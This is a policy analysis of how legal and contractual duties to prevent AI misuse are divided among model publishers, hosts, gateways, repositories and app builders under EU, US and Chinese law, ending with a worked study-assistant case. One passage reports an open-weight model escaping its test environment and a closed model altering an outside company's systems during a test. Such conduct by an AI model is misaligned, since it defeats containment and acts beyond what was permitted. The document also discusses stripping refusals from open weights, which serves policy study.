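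A host's duties change if it offers more than the model. A host that runs a chat page under its own name has supplied a system and must tell visitors that they are talking to an AI. The same would be true of a gateway with its own chat page, but not of the coding assistant's host, which only answers requests from the app builder's software.

The model duties are hardest to assign when a publisher keeps its model out of the EU. Tencent, for example, has released some of its Hunyuan models under a licence that doesn't apply there. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the original developer keeps the model duties unless it has explicitly excluded distribution in the EU. If it has, a company that builds the model into a product for Europeans takes them on. It is unclear who has the duties if a host sells only access to the model. The host would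 be the first company to supply the model in the EU, but it neither developed the model nor put its name on it. A host can avoid the question by checking each model's licence for excluded territories before listing it.

The Act also leaves in place the EU Digital Services Act's protections for intermediaries. A company that stores material for its users isn't liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, provided it removes the material promptly once it finds out. This protection fits a repository well, since other people upload the models, but fits an inference host poorly, because the host's own machines generate the answers. A company that merely transmits information has stronger protection, but only if it doesn't choose the recipient. OpenRouter chooses a host for each request, so it may not qualify.

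### Who can be sued over defective software

The AI Act lets authorities fine companies but does little for people who are harmed. From 9 December 2026, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) lets people claim compensation for defective software without proving that anyone was careless. It covers products that reach the market after that date. Each member state must write the directive into its own law, and a victim generally can't use it against a company until the state has done so.

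Suppose the coding assistant deletes a folder of family photographs from a user's computer. The user can sue the company selling the assistant, which counts as the manufacturer. If a fault in the model caused the deletion, the user may also be able to sue the model's developer, as the manufacturer of a defective component. The host might also count as a component manufacturer, because the directive treats a digital service as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the user can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. A distributor becomes liable if it can't name one of these companies within a month of being asked.

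Companies can't use their terms to escape these claims, though they can agree among themselves who finally pays. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume the product was defective if the company refuses. This gives app builders a second reason to get records from their hosts, since they could lose the case over a missing log.

The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a volunteer publishes a small model for free and the app builder puts it into the assistant, the user can sue only the app builder. A company that publishes weights to sell hosting or support is probably acting commercially. It is less clear how a court would treat a large company that gives a model away mainly for its reputation. An app builder that chooses such a model should assume that it may have to pay the whole claim.

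The directive offers much less to victims of deliberate misuse. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, or damage to private property or data, so a business whose login page was attacked is excluded. Stolen data isn't covered unless someone destroyed or corrupted it. A victim would also have to show that the assistant was defective, which is difficult if it did what its user asked.

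### American laws for the largest developers

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Frontier developers must publish a report when they release such a model and must report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. According to the law firm Pillsbury's *California AI law table*, these larger developers must also provide an anonymous channel for whistleblowers.

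The developer must have used that much computing itself, so a company that trains someone else's frontier model a little further doesn't qualify, and neither do hosts, gateways or app builders. Open-weight publishers have no exemption, because releasing a model for others to copy counts as deploying it. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's definitions closely, and the act applies to the same developers from 1 January 2027.

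A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore be subject to systemic-risk duties in the EU but none under either state law. That gap is defensible if the states want to cover only the few companies that could cause a catastrophe. It also means no party in the chain has duties under the two state laws for most models that app builders use.

### California's rules on marking and revoking

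Another California law, SB 942 (the AI Transparency Act), requires developers to cut off some licensees. It became operative on 2 August 2026, after California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) delayed it. It covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that has more than a million monthly users and is publicly accessible in California. The developer must offer a free tool for detecting the system's content and put a hidden, hard-to-remove mark in the images, video and audio the system makes.

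If the developer licenses the system to another company, the contract must require that company to keep the system able to add the mark. Under the text in Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act and Amendment*, a developer that learns a licensee has changed the system so that it can no longer add the mark must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The licensee must then stop using the system.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation for the developer, so revoking a license ten days late could cost $50,000. A licensee that continues after revocation can face a court order and legal fees. The developer's deadline to revoke starts when it discovers a licensee's violation, but the law doesn't require developers to look for violations, so a developer that never checks its licensees may never have to act.

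The duty works well for a closed system, because the developer can end the licensee's access, but it fits badly with open weights. Apache 2.0 doesn't require licensees to keep a mark, and the publisher can't revoke its permissions if they remove one. A publisher covered by the law would therefore need a custom licence for an image model, and a licensee whose licence was revoked would still have the files. It is also unclear which publishers the law covers, because people who download weights and run them privately may or may not count as monthly users.

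Under AB 853, sites that let Californians download a generative system's code or weights must not knowingly make available a system that doesn't place the disclosures SB 942 requires. This duty starts on 1 January 2027 and, as Mayer Brown (2025) notes, applies whether or not the terms involve payment. The law calls these sites hosting platforms, but the definition describes repositories such as Hugging Face, not inference hosts. From the same date, large social media, file-sharing, messaging and search services must detect standard origin data in what people post and show it to users. Pillsbury's table gives August 2026 for this second duty, but the statute sets 1 January 2027.

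The repository rule has two gaps in its wording. The required marks apply only to images, video and audio, but the definition of a generative system includes text. Read literally, the rule could keep every text model off the site, which the legislature is very unlikely to have intended. The rule also does not specify whether the ban covers a system with only 500 users, whose developer has no duty to add marks. The sensible reading is that repositories must refuse only systems that the law already requires to carry marks.

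A repository with 2 million models can't test them all, and the word "knowingly" means it probably doesn't have to. It should have a way to receive complaints and should record how it dealt with each. The clause that counts each day as a new violation doesn't cover repositories, so one that reacts slowly risks less than a developer does.

### The federal review before release

No federal statute requires companies to test a model's safety before releasing it. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. According to an October analysis in Lawfare, the framework amounts to licensing in practice because the government had already used export controls against Anthropic. The administration has disclosed little about how the review works, but the review reportedly excludes open-weight models.

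MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, objects to that exclusion in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. He argues that open and closed models can misbehave in the same ways. Security researchers reported that the open-weight Kimi K3 had escaped from its test environment, and Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 altered an outside company's systems during a test. Meta planned to release the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason to test it less just because anyone will be able to download it.

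Reviewers should test what an open model can do after someone has removed its refusals. This is the better answer to the common objection that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. The test is more useful for an open model than for a closed one, because nobody can withdraw the weights afterwards. MacCarthy instead answers that people can remove a closed model's safeguards too, through further training or by training another model on its answers. This is the weakest part of the argument, because a closed-model developer can monitor and stop further training on its own service, and training a new model on the original's answers leaves the original's safeguards in place.

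The strongest argument for the exclusion is that Chinese publishers could ignore a voluntary review. American publishers that want good relations with the government might then release their models later, or not at all, while their customers downloaded unreviewed Chinese ones. MacCarthy would instead require the review for any model sold in the United States. The government would enforce this through cloud companies and repositories such as Hugging Face, and would seek China's cooperation.

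Like a ban on hosting, that would have little effect on small models. The objection about Chinese publishers is therefore a good reason to start with the largest models, where a review matters most and the government has some leverage through hosts, but it doesn't justify leaving out every open-weight model.

### China's labelling rules

China's rules on labelling AI-generated content divide one duty among several parties. Four government agencies issued the rules in March 2025, and the rules took effect on 1 September 2025. A company that provides a generative service must add noticeable labels to content that could mislead people. It must also put a hidden label that identifies the service in the file's metadata.

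App stores reviewing an app must ask whether it generates content with AI and, if it does, check its labelling materials. Content platforms, such as social networks, must look for the hidden label when someone posts a file and tell viewers what they find. If the label is missing but the user declares that AI made the content, the platform marks it as possibly AI-generated. If there is no label or declaration but the platform detects signs of AI, it marks the content as suspected AI-generated. Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label.

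This arrangement doesn't depend on any one party. If an app builder leaves out the labels, the app store can catch the omission before people install the app, and the content platform may notice the unlabelled picture later. California's arrangement is partly similar, but its platforms look for origin data already in the file and don't have to judge files without any.

The rules also let a service give a user content without a visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the service must then keep a record of that user for at least six months. An earlier Chinese regulation, from 2023, requires services that discover illegal use to act against the user, for example by suspending their access, and to keep records and report the use. None of the EU or American laws described above requires a host to cut off an abusive user.

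Chinese law defines service providers to include companies that offer generation through an API, so an inference host serving the public in China probably has to follow the labelling rules. A publisher that only posts weights doesn't provide a service and has no role under those rules. Someone who runs the weights at home can make unlabelled pictures, and the platform where they appear is the first party with a duty to detect them.

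The final table lists each party's duties, with the empty cells in bold. It leaves out general laws, such as the American duty to report child sexual abuse material, which can apply to many of these companies.

| Party | EU AI Act, now | EU AI Act, high-risk uses from December 2027 | EU product liability | California and New York frontier laws | California marking law | China's labelling rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
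| Weight publisher | Copyright policy and training summary; documentation unless exempt; testing and risk reduction for systemic-risk models | Written agreement with the system's provider | Can be sued if the release is commercial | Reports above 10²⁶ operations | Marks and 96-hour revocation above a million users | **None** |
| Closed-model developer | The same, without the exemption | Written agreement with the system's provider | Can be sued | Reports above 10²⁶ operations | Marks and 96-hour revocation above a million users | Labels, if it serves the Chinese public |
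| Repository | **None** | **Probably none** | **Probably none** | **None** | From January 2027, must not knowingly offer systems without required marks | **Unclear** |
| Inference host or cloud marketplace | **None**, unless it sells its own product | Written agreement with the system's provider | Perhaps, as a service the product needs | **None** | Must keep the marks working if it licenses the system | Probably labels |
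| Gateway | **None**, unless it sells its own product | Written agreement with the system's provider | Perhaps, as a service the product needs | **None** | **None** | **Unclear** |
| App builder | Telling users it is AI; marks; safeguards against banned sexual images | Full provider duties if its product is high-risk | Can be sued | **None** | Must keep the marks working if it licenses the system | Labels |
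| Business customer | Must not make banned sexual images | Human oversight, monitoring and six months of logs | **None**, unless it modifies the product | **None** | **None** | Must declare AI content it posts |

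## Proposed ways to divide the duties

Current laws require little of inference hosts and gateways, even though these companies can often read the requests they handle. Several groups have proposed fuller divisions of duties. Their proposals assign duties based on what a company controls, its business role, how easily a regulator can reach it, or whether it made the model. They mostly agree on simple cases, such as a developer testing its model before release, but disagree when the company that could notice misuse had little part in making it possible.

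### Duties that follow control

In *Responsibility follows control*, a July 2026 essay on his site dri.es, Dries Buytaert, founder of the website-building software Drupal, argues that people make the choices that lead to harm at different points, and that whoever controls a choice should answer for it because they could have changed the outcome. A developer decides how to train a model and whether to release it. A product builder decides which data and tools the model can reach and which actions need a person's approval.

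With open weights, more companies make these choices, and Buytaert would divide the duties in the same way. Developers would be responsible for testing and release decisions, repositories for the origin and integrity of files, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this with the rules on drunk driving. American states license bars and set alcohol limits for drivers, and in many states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later causes harm.

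Buytaert gives no duty to gateways or to companies that host open-weight models for others. But a host resembles the bar, since it deals with the customer and can stop serving. A bartender has to react to a customer who is visibly drunk, but doesn't have to test everyone's breath. A host's control doesn't by itself settle whether it must scan requests or only act on misuse it learns about. That also depends on how costly and intrusive scanning would be.

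### Duties fitted to business roles

BSA, a trade association for software companies, argues in *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* (2026) that lawmakers should match each duty to a company's role, because a company can't carry out a duty that depends on facts it doesn't have. Developers know how they built a model, integrators know what they changed when they put it into a product, and deployers know how they use the product. BSA cites privacy laws as a precedent. These laws distinguish controllers, which decide how and why to process personal data, from processors, which handle data on a controller's instructions.

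BSA's members sell software to other businesses, and many would count as developers or integrators. They would benefit from rules that leave oversight of a product's use to the customer. But their argument has some basis, because the company selling the coding assistant, for example, knows more than the model's publisher about who its users are.

BSA's three roles don't follow from its premise. An inference host may read every request, so it has information about use that a developer lacks, but BSA gives it no role. BSA also considers the deployer best placed to see how a system is used. But if a dishonest firm buys the coding assistant to break into its competitors' websites, that firm is the deployer, and it has no intention of acting on what it sees.

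### Cloud companies as intermediaries for regulators

Governments already use private companies to apply some of their rules. Banks check their customers and report suspicious payments, and airlines keep passenger records and refuse boarding to certain people. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar job for companies that rent out large amounts of computing power. It argues that the most capable models need thousands of specialised chips, that few companies own that many, and that each of those companies serves several AI developers. A regulator could therefore reach many developers through a few cloud companies.

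The cloud companies would protect their customers' models from theft, keep records, verify what customers tell regulators and cut off customers that break the rules. The table summarises how feasible Heim and colleagues thought these tasks were in 2024.

| Task for the cloud company | Feasible in 2024? |
|---|---|
| Keep records of customers and how much computing they use | Yes; companies already do much of this |
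| Check the identity of large customers | Probably |
| Recognise large training jobs and large-scale answering of requests | Probably |
| Count the operations a job uses | Yes |
| Check which code or data a job uses | Not without seeing it |
| Cut off an account | Yes |
| Cut off one particular model | Not without seeing the customer's code or data |

Heim and colleagues' proposal covers companies that rent out computers. It excludes services that sell access to ready-made models, though they note that the same functions could help if governments wanted to regulate those services. The exclusion makes sense because the proposal is meant for overseeing the training and large-scale use of frontier models, which can be identified by the amount of computing involved.

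An inference host can often see the text, which a company renting out machines normally can't, but it can learn little about misuse from the amount of computing a customer uses. Someone who uses a model to help guess 3,000 passwords might use less computing than an honest user summarising a long report. A regulator could still ask hosts to keep records and cut off abusers, but it would have to choose customers by their flags and account histories rather than by the size of their jobs.

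Evading the rules would also be easier for an abuser, who can split 200 short requests among several hosts in minutes, than for a company trying to hide a training run. The company would have to split the run among several cloud companies. Heim and colleagues estimate that it would need more than ten to keep each share below the threshold, if the threshold is slightly above current models and the next generation needs about ten times as much computing.

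An intermediary may also have reasons to protect its customers. Google develops models on its own machines, and Amazon has invested in Anthropic. Heim and colleagues warn that such companies might collude on false reports, and suggest spot checks, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps licences for cloud companies. Amazon's call to officials about Claude Fable 5 shows that a company may report its business partner anyway, but regulators shouldn't rely on this.

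### Keeping most duties with the original developer

In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) propose that governments regulate a model's original developers first, and require them to consider how others might modify it. They would start with the original developers because these are generally large companies that know their models well. The companies and individuals that modify someone else's model are numerous and varied, and many are too small to afford much compliance work. They may also lack the information needed to judge the effects of their changes.

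The proposal also calls for voluntary guidance to modifiers and monitoring for harm from modified models. If enough harm occurred despite these measures, it would add direct duties for a small group of modifiers. In its sketch, these duties depend first on whether the original model is already regulated. If it is, a modifier that knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards, or had other reasons to believe its change could create an unacceptable risk, would have to register with the authorities. It would also have to show that the risk hadn't risen too far or that it had dealt with the increase.

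For a regulated model, the Williams and colleagues test would apply to someone who deliberately removes the refusals, because that person would know what the training was for. The amount of computing wouldn't matter, whereas removing refusals takes far too little to reach the EU's threshold for modifiers. A company that weakened the refusals by accident, while training the model on its customers' code, would have no duties at first. It might acquire them once its own tests showed what had happened, which could discourage it from testing. A rule based on knowledge therefore needs a separate duty to test, at least for products with many users.

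The test also relies on finding the modifier. Someone who uploads a stripped model under a false name is unlikely to register, so the repository and the hosts that offer the copy would have to enforce the rule.

The larger difficulty is that the original developer loses much of its control over a model when it publishes the weights. Williams and colleagues suggest measures such as monitoring and limiting modifications, and checking customers before letthem modify a model, but they acknowledge that many of their measures would be impractical for open models. Their preferred division therefore works best where a closed-model developer already has most of the control. They leave model repositories and hosting companies to later research.

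### Who looks for misuse across customers

Three organisations have published schemes that list duties party by party. A good way to compare them is to look at how each handles a single duty. Suppose an attacker uses accounts at twelve app builders, all of which reach the same host through one gateway. Each app builder sees a few odd requests, and only the host and the gateway can see the pattern.

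The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry project at OASIS Open, a standards body. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) divides AI systems into five layers and describes eight roles. One role is running models for others, so CoSAI recognises inference hosts, which Buytaert and BSA don't. The framework's central rule is that each activity should have "exactly one accountable party", because companies otherwise blame each other after an incident.

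CoSAI makes the organisation that uses an AI tool accountable for "Usage Monitoring & Enforcement", with support from the tool's provider and the cloud company. But that entry covers an organisation monitoring its own staff's use of outside tools, so it wouldn't help anyone find the attacker with twelve accounts. The host's tasks include enforcing access policies and checking outputs, which could reveal individual bad requests. However, the tables that assign accountability have no separate column for the host, so an app builder using them would have to decide whether its host counts as the model provider or the cloud company.

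CoSAI treats a gateway as a feature of a cloud platform rather than as a company. But it makes platform providers responsible for offering one connection and consistent security controls when an app uses several models, which is close to what OpenRouter sells. A gateway company could accept that description of its role and the duty that comes with it.

The rule of one accountable party is useful but hard to follow. CoSAI itself has the app builder and the agent platform share accountability for agents that mostly act without supervision. Detecting the attacker with twelve accounts also requires two companies, since the host has the flags and the gateway knows which customers sent the requests. The rule could still work if one company were accountable for the result and the other had a specific duty to supply information.

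The Partnership on AI, a non-profit group of companies, researchers and civil society organizations, held a workshop on open models with GitHub in April 2024. The resulting guidance, *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, lists 15 safeguards and assigns each to one or more parties. It gives publishers and app builders primary responsibility for monitoring misuse, and hosting services a secondary role.

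It is odd that the list by Srikumar and colleagues makes publishers primarily responsible for monitoring misuse, because a publisher usually sees no requests to its open-weight model. The explanation under the list is more sensible. It recommends that publishers watch public forums and reports, while services that run models online "should directly monitor" their use. The list also makes hosting services primarily responsible for punishing violations, so a host that follows only the list would have to punish misuse without being the main party looking for it.

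The categories cause part of the confusion. "Model hosting services" includes repositories such as Hugging Face as well as services that run models. A company that sells access to a hosted model through an API also fits the description of an app or service developer, which has primary responsibility for monitoring. The same host could therefore have primary or secondary responsibility for monitoring, depending on which description it chose.

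*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), from the American standards agency NIST, puts the developer in charge. It advises developers to monitor each channel through which people reach a model, and to ask the channels' operators to monitor too and share what they find. A channel can be a cloud company's API, a repository or another company's modified version. A closed-model developer could then combine reports from several marketplaces, but the publisher of an open-weight model has no power over hosts and would depend on them to agree to its request.

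| Scheme | Who looks for misuse across customers | Where a gateway fits |
|---|---|---|
| CoSAI | Nobody specifically; each organisation watches its own use of AI tools | A platform feature, not one of the eight roles |
| Srikumar and colleagues | Publishers and app builders first, hosts second; services that run models online should monitor directly | Not among the listed parties |
| NIST | The developer, with help from its distribution channels | Not among the listed parties, but could count as a channel |
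| BSA | Nobody specifically; the deployer is best placed to see how a system is used | Not among the three roles |

An app builder can use any of these schemes as a checklist for its own contracts, but none lists separate duties for the gateway. The builder should therefore add gateway duties, including at least tracing flags to customers and handling refused requests.

NIST's guidance is voluntary, and the January 2025 version is a draft. NIST took comments on it until 15 March 2025 (*Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, 2025). The draft was still an active project as of August 2025, according to a March 2026 update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024). NIST wrote it partly to carry out President Biden's order on AI, which President Trump revoked in the month the draft appeared. A contract that cites the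 January 2025 text should copy out the practices it relies on, because that text is a draft.

### Turning a scheme into law

A published scheme binds a company only if a law or contract adopts it. Lawmakers who adopt one will also adopt its definitions. A bill that gives duties to developers, integrators and deployers, as BSA defines them, would cover a host only if the host also made or used a system. A bill that covers anyone who provides access to a model would include hosts and perhaps gateways.

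Governments have considered several ways of regulating the companies in the middle, but most don't involve looking for misuse. The Commerce Department's unfinished 2024 rule was mainly about checking the identity of cloud companies' foreign customers. Heim and colleagues explain that it would also have let the government order a cloud company to restrict foreign customers with a pattern of malicious hacking. That is closer to a duty to cut off abusers, but the government would have had to identify the pattern. Heim and colleagues would extend identity checks to domestic customers that use very large amounts of computing, and would let the government make cloud companies halt training that breaks safety rules.

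The Trump administration has reportedly considered making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. This would limit which models hosts could offer, but would not set how closely they must monitor their customers. Williams and colleagues expected a British bill in 2025 that would put duties on developers of the most powerful models. They also described a planned criminal offence covering models optimised to make child sexual abuse material. Neither measure, as they described it, required hosts to monitor their customers.

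Anyone reading a pending bill in Congress or a European proposal should check its definitions before its list of duties, because a company that neither trains models nor sells a finished product may not be covered. If the bill covers hosts, the next thing to check is whether they must search for misuse or only act on misuse they already know about. The American law on child sexual abuse material doesn't require hosts to search, so a host that never scans its traffic may never have anything to report.

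### A host that has promised not to look

Suppose a host has promised the company selling the coding assistant that it won't read, scan or store any requests. One of the assistant's users then asks for help guessing passwords. The host has the machines to run a classifier on the request, but has agreed not to.

Under Buytaert's principle, the host's responsibility depends on when its control is judged. During the attack, the host has little control because its promise prevents it from seeing the request. Earlier, though, it chose whether to make that promise and to which customer. That choice should count, because otherwise any company could escape a duty by signing a contract that made the duty impossible to perform.

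Under BSA's privacy comparison, by contrast, the host would resemble a data processor following its customer's instructions, and the customer would have to watch its own users. This is reasonable unless the customer is careless or dishonest, in which case nobody watches the users.

The cloud proposal would still require the host to identify its customers and record when each account was active. Those records could help investigators find the right account after the website's owner complained, though they wouldn't reveal the attack itself. Putting the duty on the original developer helps only with a closed model, because its developer can forbid hosts from making such promises. Anthropic's storage conditions for Claude Fable have roughly that effect.

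The best answer combines the first two principles. The host may transfer the duty to monitor, but it remains responsible for choosing a customer that can carry it out. If 50 of a host's 1,000 customers want this promise, the host can ask those 50 for their monitoring plans, a contact who answers at weekends and permission to suspend them after a credible outside complaint. It would still miss a customer that lied about its plans, but it could end the promise once a victim came forward. A host that isn't willing to check those 50 customers shouldn't offer the promise.

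### A publisher that foresees misuse but cannot see it

Suppose a publisher tests its new open-weight coding model and finds that, with the refusals trained out, the model is good at breaking into badly protected websites. The publisher expects some people to use it that way. After release, the publisher will have no logs, no accounts to close and no way to withdraw the model.

BSA would probably limit the publisher's duty to describing what it knows, because the publisher lacks information about later use. That is a reason not to require monitoring, but it doesn't justify releasing the model without precautions against a problem the publisher has already found. The control principle works better here because the publisher fully controlled the decision to release, and so is responsible for what it knew and did at that point.

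Buytaert would rarely let a government block the release. He would require clear evidence that the model makes catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. He counts mass casualties or comparable harm as catastrophic, but not ordinary fraud and abuse. Break-ins at badly protected websites would normally fail the first test, and if other models could do the same work, blocking this one would probably fail the second. The publisher could release the model but would still be accountable for its testing.

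His comparison with Drupal is less helpful here. Drupal's security team keeps a reported flaw private while it prepares a fix, then tells site owners to upgrade. Site owners want the fix because the flaw leaves their sites open to attack. A person who has removed a model's refusals to attack websites doesn't want the refusals back, so the publisher has to act before release.

Williams and colleagues suggest that a developer leave a margin in its safety assessment for changes that others are likely to make. For this model, the publisher would judge the risk using the version without refusals. NIST recommends a similar margin and suggests that developers consider offering a model through an API before publishing the weights. The publisher could, for example, run the model on its own service for two months, record what abusers try and use the results to train a classifier for hosts. The publisher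 would lose users because of the delay, and people may behave differently when they are monitored. But it might have no other chance to see real misuse directly.

After release, the publisher's duties are modest. NIST advises publishers of open weights to keep a channel for reports of misuse and to work with hosting platforms on versions people have made for harmful purposes. A publisher should be liable for later attacks if it hid what it found or skipped an easy precaution, but not merely because it foresaw misuse, since almost any capable coding model will help some attackers.

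### Surveillance, cost and evasion

A duty to look for misuse would make hosts monitor millions of people who have done nothing wrong. Williams and colleagues warn that developers trying to comply with such duties might store conversations for long periods. Governments can also demand the data that companies keep. Heim and colleagues report that in 2022 the US government used its foreign-intelligence powers to make Microsoft give it access to at least 42,000 customer accounts.

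Supporters of monitoring reply that hosts can often detect abuse without reading everything. NIST suggests low-cost automated checks, followed by human review of the few cases they flag. Srikumar and colleagues point to encrypted messaging, where studies found that services could reduce abuse without always having access to the messages. That comparison is only partly convincing, because people who receive abusive messages can report the sender, whereas the owner of an attacked website often doesn't know that an AI model was involved, let alone which host ran it. Hosts therefore need to do some automated checking of the text, but lawmakers can limit how long hosts keep the text and let them report a customer only when they have reasonable grounds for suspicion.

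Cost is the main objection for small companies. If a classifier and a few reviewers cost a host $400,000 a year, that would be 0.2% of revenue for a host earning $200 million and 20% for one earning $2 million. Buytaert fears that rules that only the largest AI companies can meet would protect those companies from competition without making anyone safer. Heim and colleagues expect their proposal to have little effect on competition, because it applies only to companies that can support very large AI projects. That reasoning doesn't apply to inference hosts, because a small host can serve a password guesser as well as a large one can.

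If small hosts were entirely exempt, abusers could move to them. A better rule would give every host the inexpensive duties, such as knowing its customers, answering reports and keeping account records, and require scanning only above a certain volume of traffic. Small hosts could also share the cost of scanning if a gateway ran one classifier for all the hosts it uses, or if a publisher supplied one with its model.

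Stricter hosts may also drive customers to run models themselves or to buy from hosts in other countries. Heim and colleagues warn that a country acting alone could lose both the business and the ability to monitor the riskiest customers. They propose an international body similar to the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering, and discuss allowing exports of advanced chips only to countries that join. They acknowledge that these export limits could hurt the American chip industry and would work only while the United States and its allies lead in chipmaking.

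Limiting chip exports might influence a government that wants large data centres, but it would do little about misuse of small models. The remaining options for small models are precautions by the publisher and better protection for the targets of misuse, such as a login page that locks an account after ten wrong passwords.

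## A worked division for one application

A ten-person company sells a study assistant to 50,000 university students. The assistant explains lecture notes, sets practice questions and helps with programming exercises. It uses an open-weight model with an Apache 2.0 licence, trained with too little computing to count as a systemic-risk model in the EU. The company buys access through a gateway, which splits requests between two hosts.

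The case is invented, but most of its rules come from real documents. The gateway works like OpenRouter. Host A's terms follow DeepInfra's *Terms of Service* (2026), and Host B's follow VESSL's. DeepInfra and VESSL both run open-weight models for customers.

The company admits only students aged 18 or over. OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026) set that minimum age and require customers to make their own users follow the terms. DeepInfra's *Privacy Policy* (2026) also asks people under 18 not to use its services. A version for schools would need written agreement from the gateway and both hosts.

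### Ten duties and five parties

In the table, "yes", "partly" or "no" shows whether a party can carry out the duty. "Contract" or "law" shows what obliges it to, and "optional" means neither does. The party marked "leads" has the duty, and those marked "helps" must supply something.

| Duty | Publisher | Host A | Host B | Gateway | Study company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the user | No | Partly, optional | Partly, optional | Partly, optional, helps | Yes, optional, **leads** |
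| Screen requests | No | Yes, optional | Yes, optional | Yes, optional, helps | Yes, optional, **leads** |
| Screen answers | No | Yes, optional | Yes, optional | Yes, optional | Yes, optional, **leads** |
| Detect patterns | No | Partly, optional, helps | Partly, optional, helps | Partly, optional, helps | Yes, optional, **leads** |
| Suspend a user | No | Partly, optional, helps | Partly, optional, helps | Partly, contract | Yes, contract, **leads** |
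| Suspend the app | No | Partly, optional | Partly, optional | Yes, contract, **leads** | Yes, optional, helps |
| Withdraw a model version | Partly, optional, helps | Yes, optional, helps | Yes, optional, helps | Yes, optional | Yes, optional, **leads** |
| Keep logs | No | Partly, optional, helps | Partly, optional, helps | Partly, optional, helps | Yes, optional, **leads** |
| Report to authorities | No | Yes, law | Yes, law | Yes, law | Yes, law, **leads** |
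| Warn the other parties | Partly, optional, helps | Partly, optional, helps | Partly, optional, helps | Yes, optional, helps | Yes, contract, **leads** |

"Law" in the reporting row means the US legal duty to report child sexual abuse material. Each company has to report what it finds, so the study company can't take on that duty for the others.

The company leads nine of the ten duties, but nothing obliges it to act on six of them. It still has a strong reason to act, because OpenRouter makes customers responsible for everything their users do. If the company never screened requests, it would not break any promise until a student broke a rule, but it would then be responsible for the result.

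The duties in the hosts' cells are weaker than they look. VESSL may run automated filters, but it doesn't commit to running them, so the company can't rely on them. DeepInfra promises not to keep customers' text beyond the request, except for records it needs to investigate abuse. The company has no contract with either host, so it can't demand those records directly.

### Closing the gaps

Comparing what each party can do with what it has promised shows seven gaps.

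| Gap | Step |
|---|---|
| The hosts can't tell students apart | The company sends a random ID for each student |
| The gateway may choose a host that nobody has checked | The company allows only Host A and Host B |
| Nobody has promised to screen answers | The company runs a classifier on requests and answers |
| Each host sees only some of a student's sessions | The company counts flags per student and keeps conversations for 30 days |
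| A suspended student's requests could still get through | The company's server checks the student's status before sending anything |
| A host can change how it runs the model without notice | The company sends 30 test questions to each host every week |
| Nobody knows whom to call | Each party names a contact, who replies within an hour if someone is in danger or an attack is under way, and otherwise within a working day |

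A random ID is safer than the hashed username or email address that OpenAI suggests, provided that only the company holds the list linking IDs to names. Hashing turns an address into a scrambled code, but anyone with a list of students' addresses could hash them all and match the results, and university addresses are easy to guess. OpenRouter doesn't delete activity logs on request, but if a student asks for deletion, the company can delete the list entry that connects the student to those logs.

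OpenRouter sends a host a scrambled identity only when the host requires one, so the company should ask whether both hosts do. OpenRouter also lets a company register and deactivate its users, but deactivated users can still send requests. A company that relied on deactivation would wrongly think it had suspended a student.

The company can restrict the gateway to two hosts with one setting. In OpenRouter's routing rules, a host's bare name covers most of the versions of a model that the host offers, including those with lower numerical precision, so the company should use the longer label that specifies the precision. A short list of hosts also means more outages. If each host is unavailable 1% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both will be down together for about 53 minutes a year.

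The gateway can block requests that match patterns the company writes. According to OpenRouter, these filters check users' messages, so they don't replace a check on answers. It also says they do nothing until an administrator assigns them to a key, a person or a whole workspace. The company could instead run requests and answers through the free service described in OpenAI's *Moderation*, but OpenAI would then receive the students' text and need its own column in the table. The company could avoid this by running an open-weight classifier, but it would have to pay for a machine.

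The weekly test may need permission. OpenRouter's terms require written approval for "red teaming", which includes trying to make a model break its rules. OpenRouter often decides within five business days, so the company should apply before launch.

With ten staff, the company can keep two people on call at a time, so each is on duty one week in five. It can't impose a response time on the hosts, but it can ask the gateway to forward urgent messages and to confirm when a host has replied.

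### A student who builds malware in pieces

Over 24 days, a computing student has eleven sessions with the assistant. In each one, he asks for help with a small program that could be coursework. Combined, the programs steal the passwords saved in other people's browsers.

Host A serves six of the sessions and Host B five. Neither host keeps the text, and the gateway stores only details such as times and token counts, so only the study company can read the sessions together.

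The company reviews a student only after three flags in a week. If 15,000 students each send ten messages a day and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, about one student a week would reach three flags by chance.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Thursday 21:40 | The student gets a third flag in seven days. The company's software pauses his programming help and alerts the person on call. |
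| Friday 09:10 | An employee reads the eleven sessions in order and recognises what the programs do together. |
| Friday 09:40 | The employee suspends the account and preserves the conversations. |
| Friday 10:00 | The company sends the gateway the student's random ID, the request identifiers and the times. |
| Friday 11:30 | The gateway forwards the report, and both hosts preserve any abuse records they have. |
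| Friday 15:00 | The company decides whether to call the police. |

The company notices first and takes the main action. It has to tell the gateway and, through the gateway, the hosts. It probably doesn't have to tell any authority, because the reporting deadlines cover other kinds of events, but it should still call the police if the programs were already sending passwords to a working server. The publisher has little to fix, because each answer was harmless on its own.

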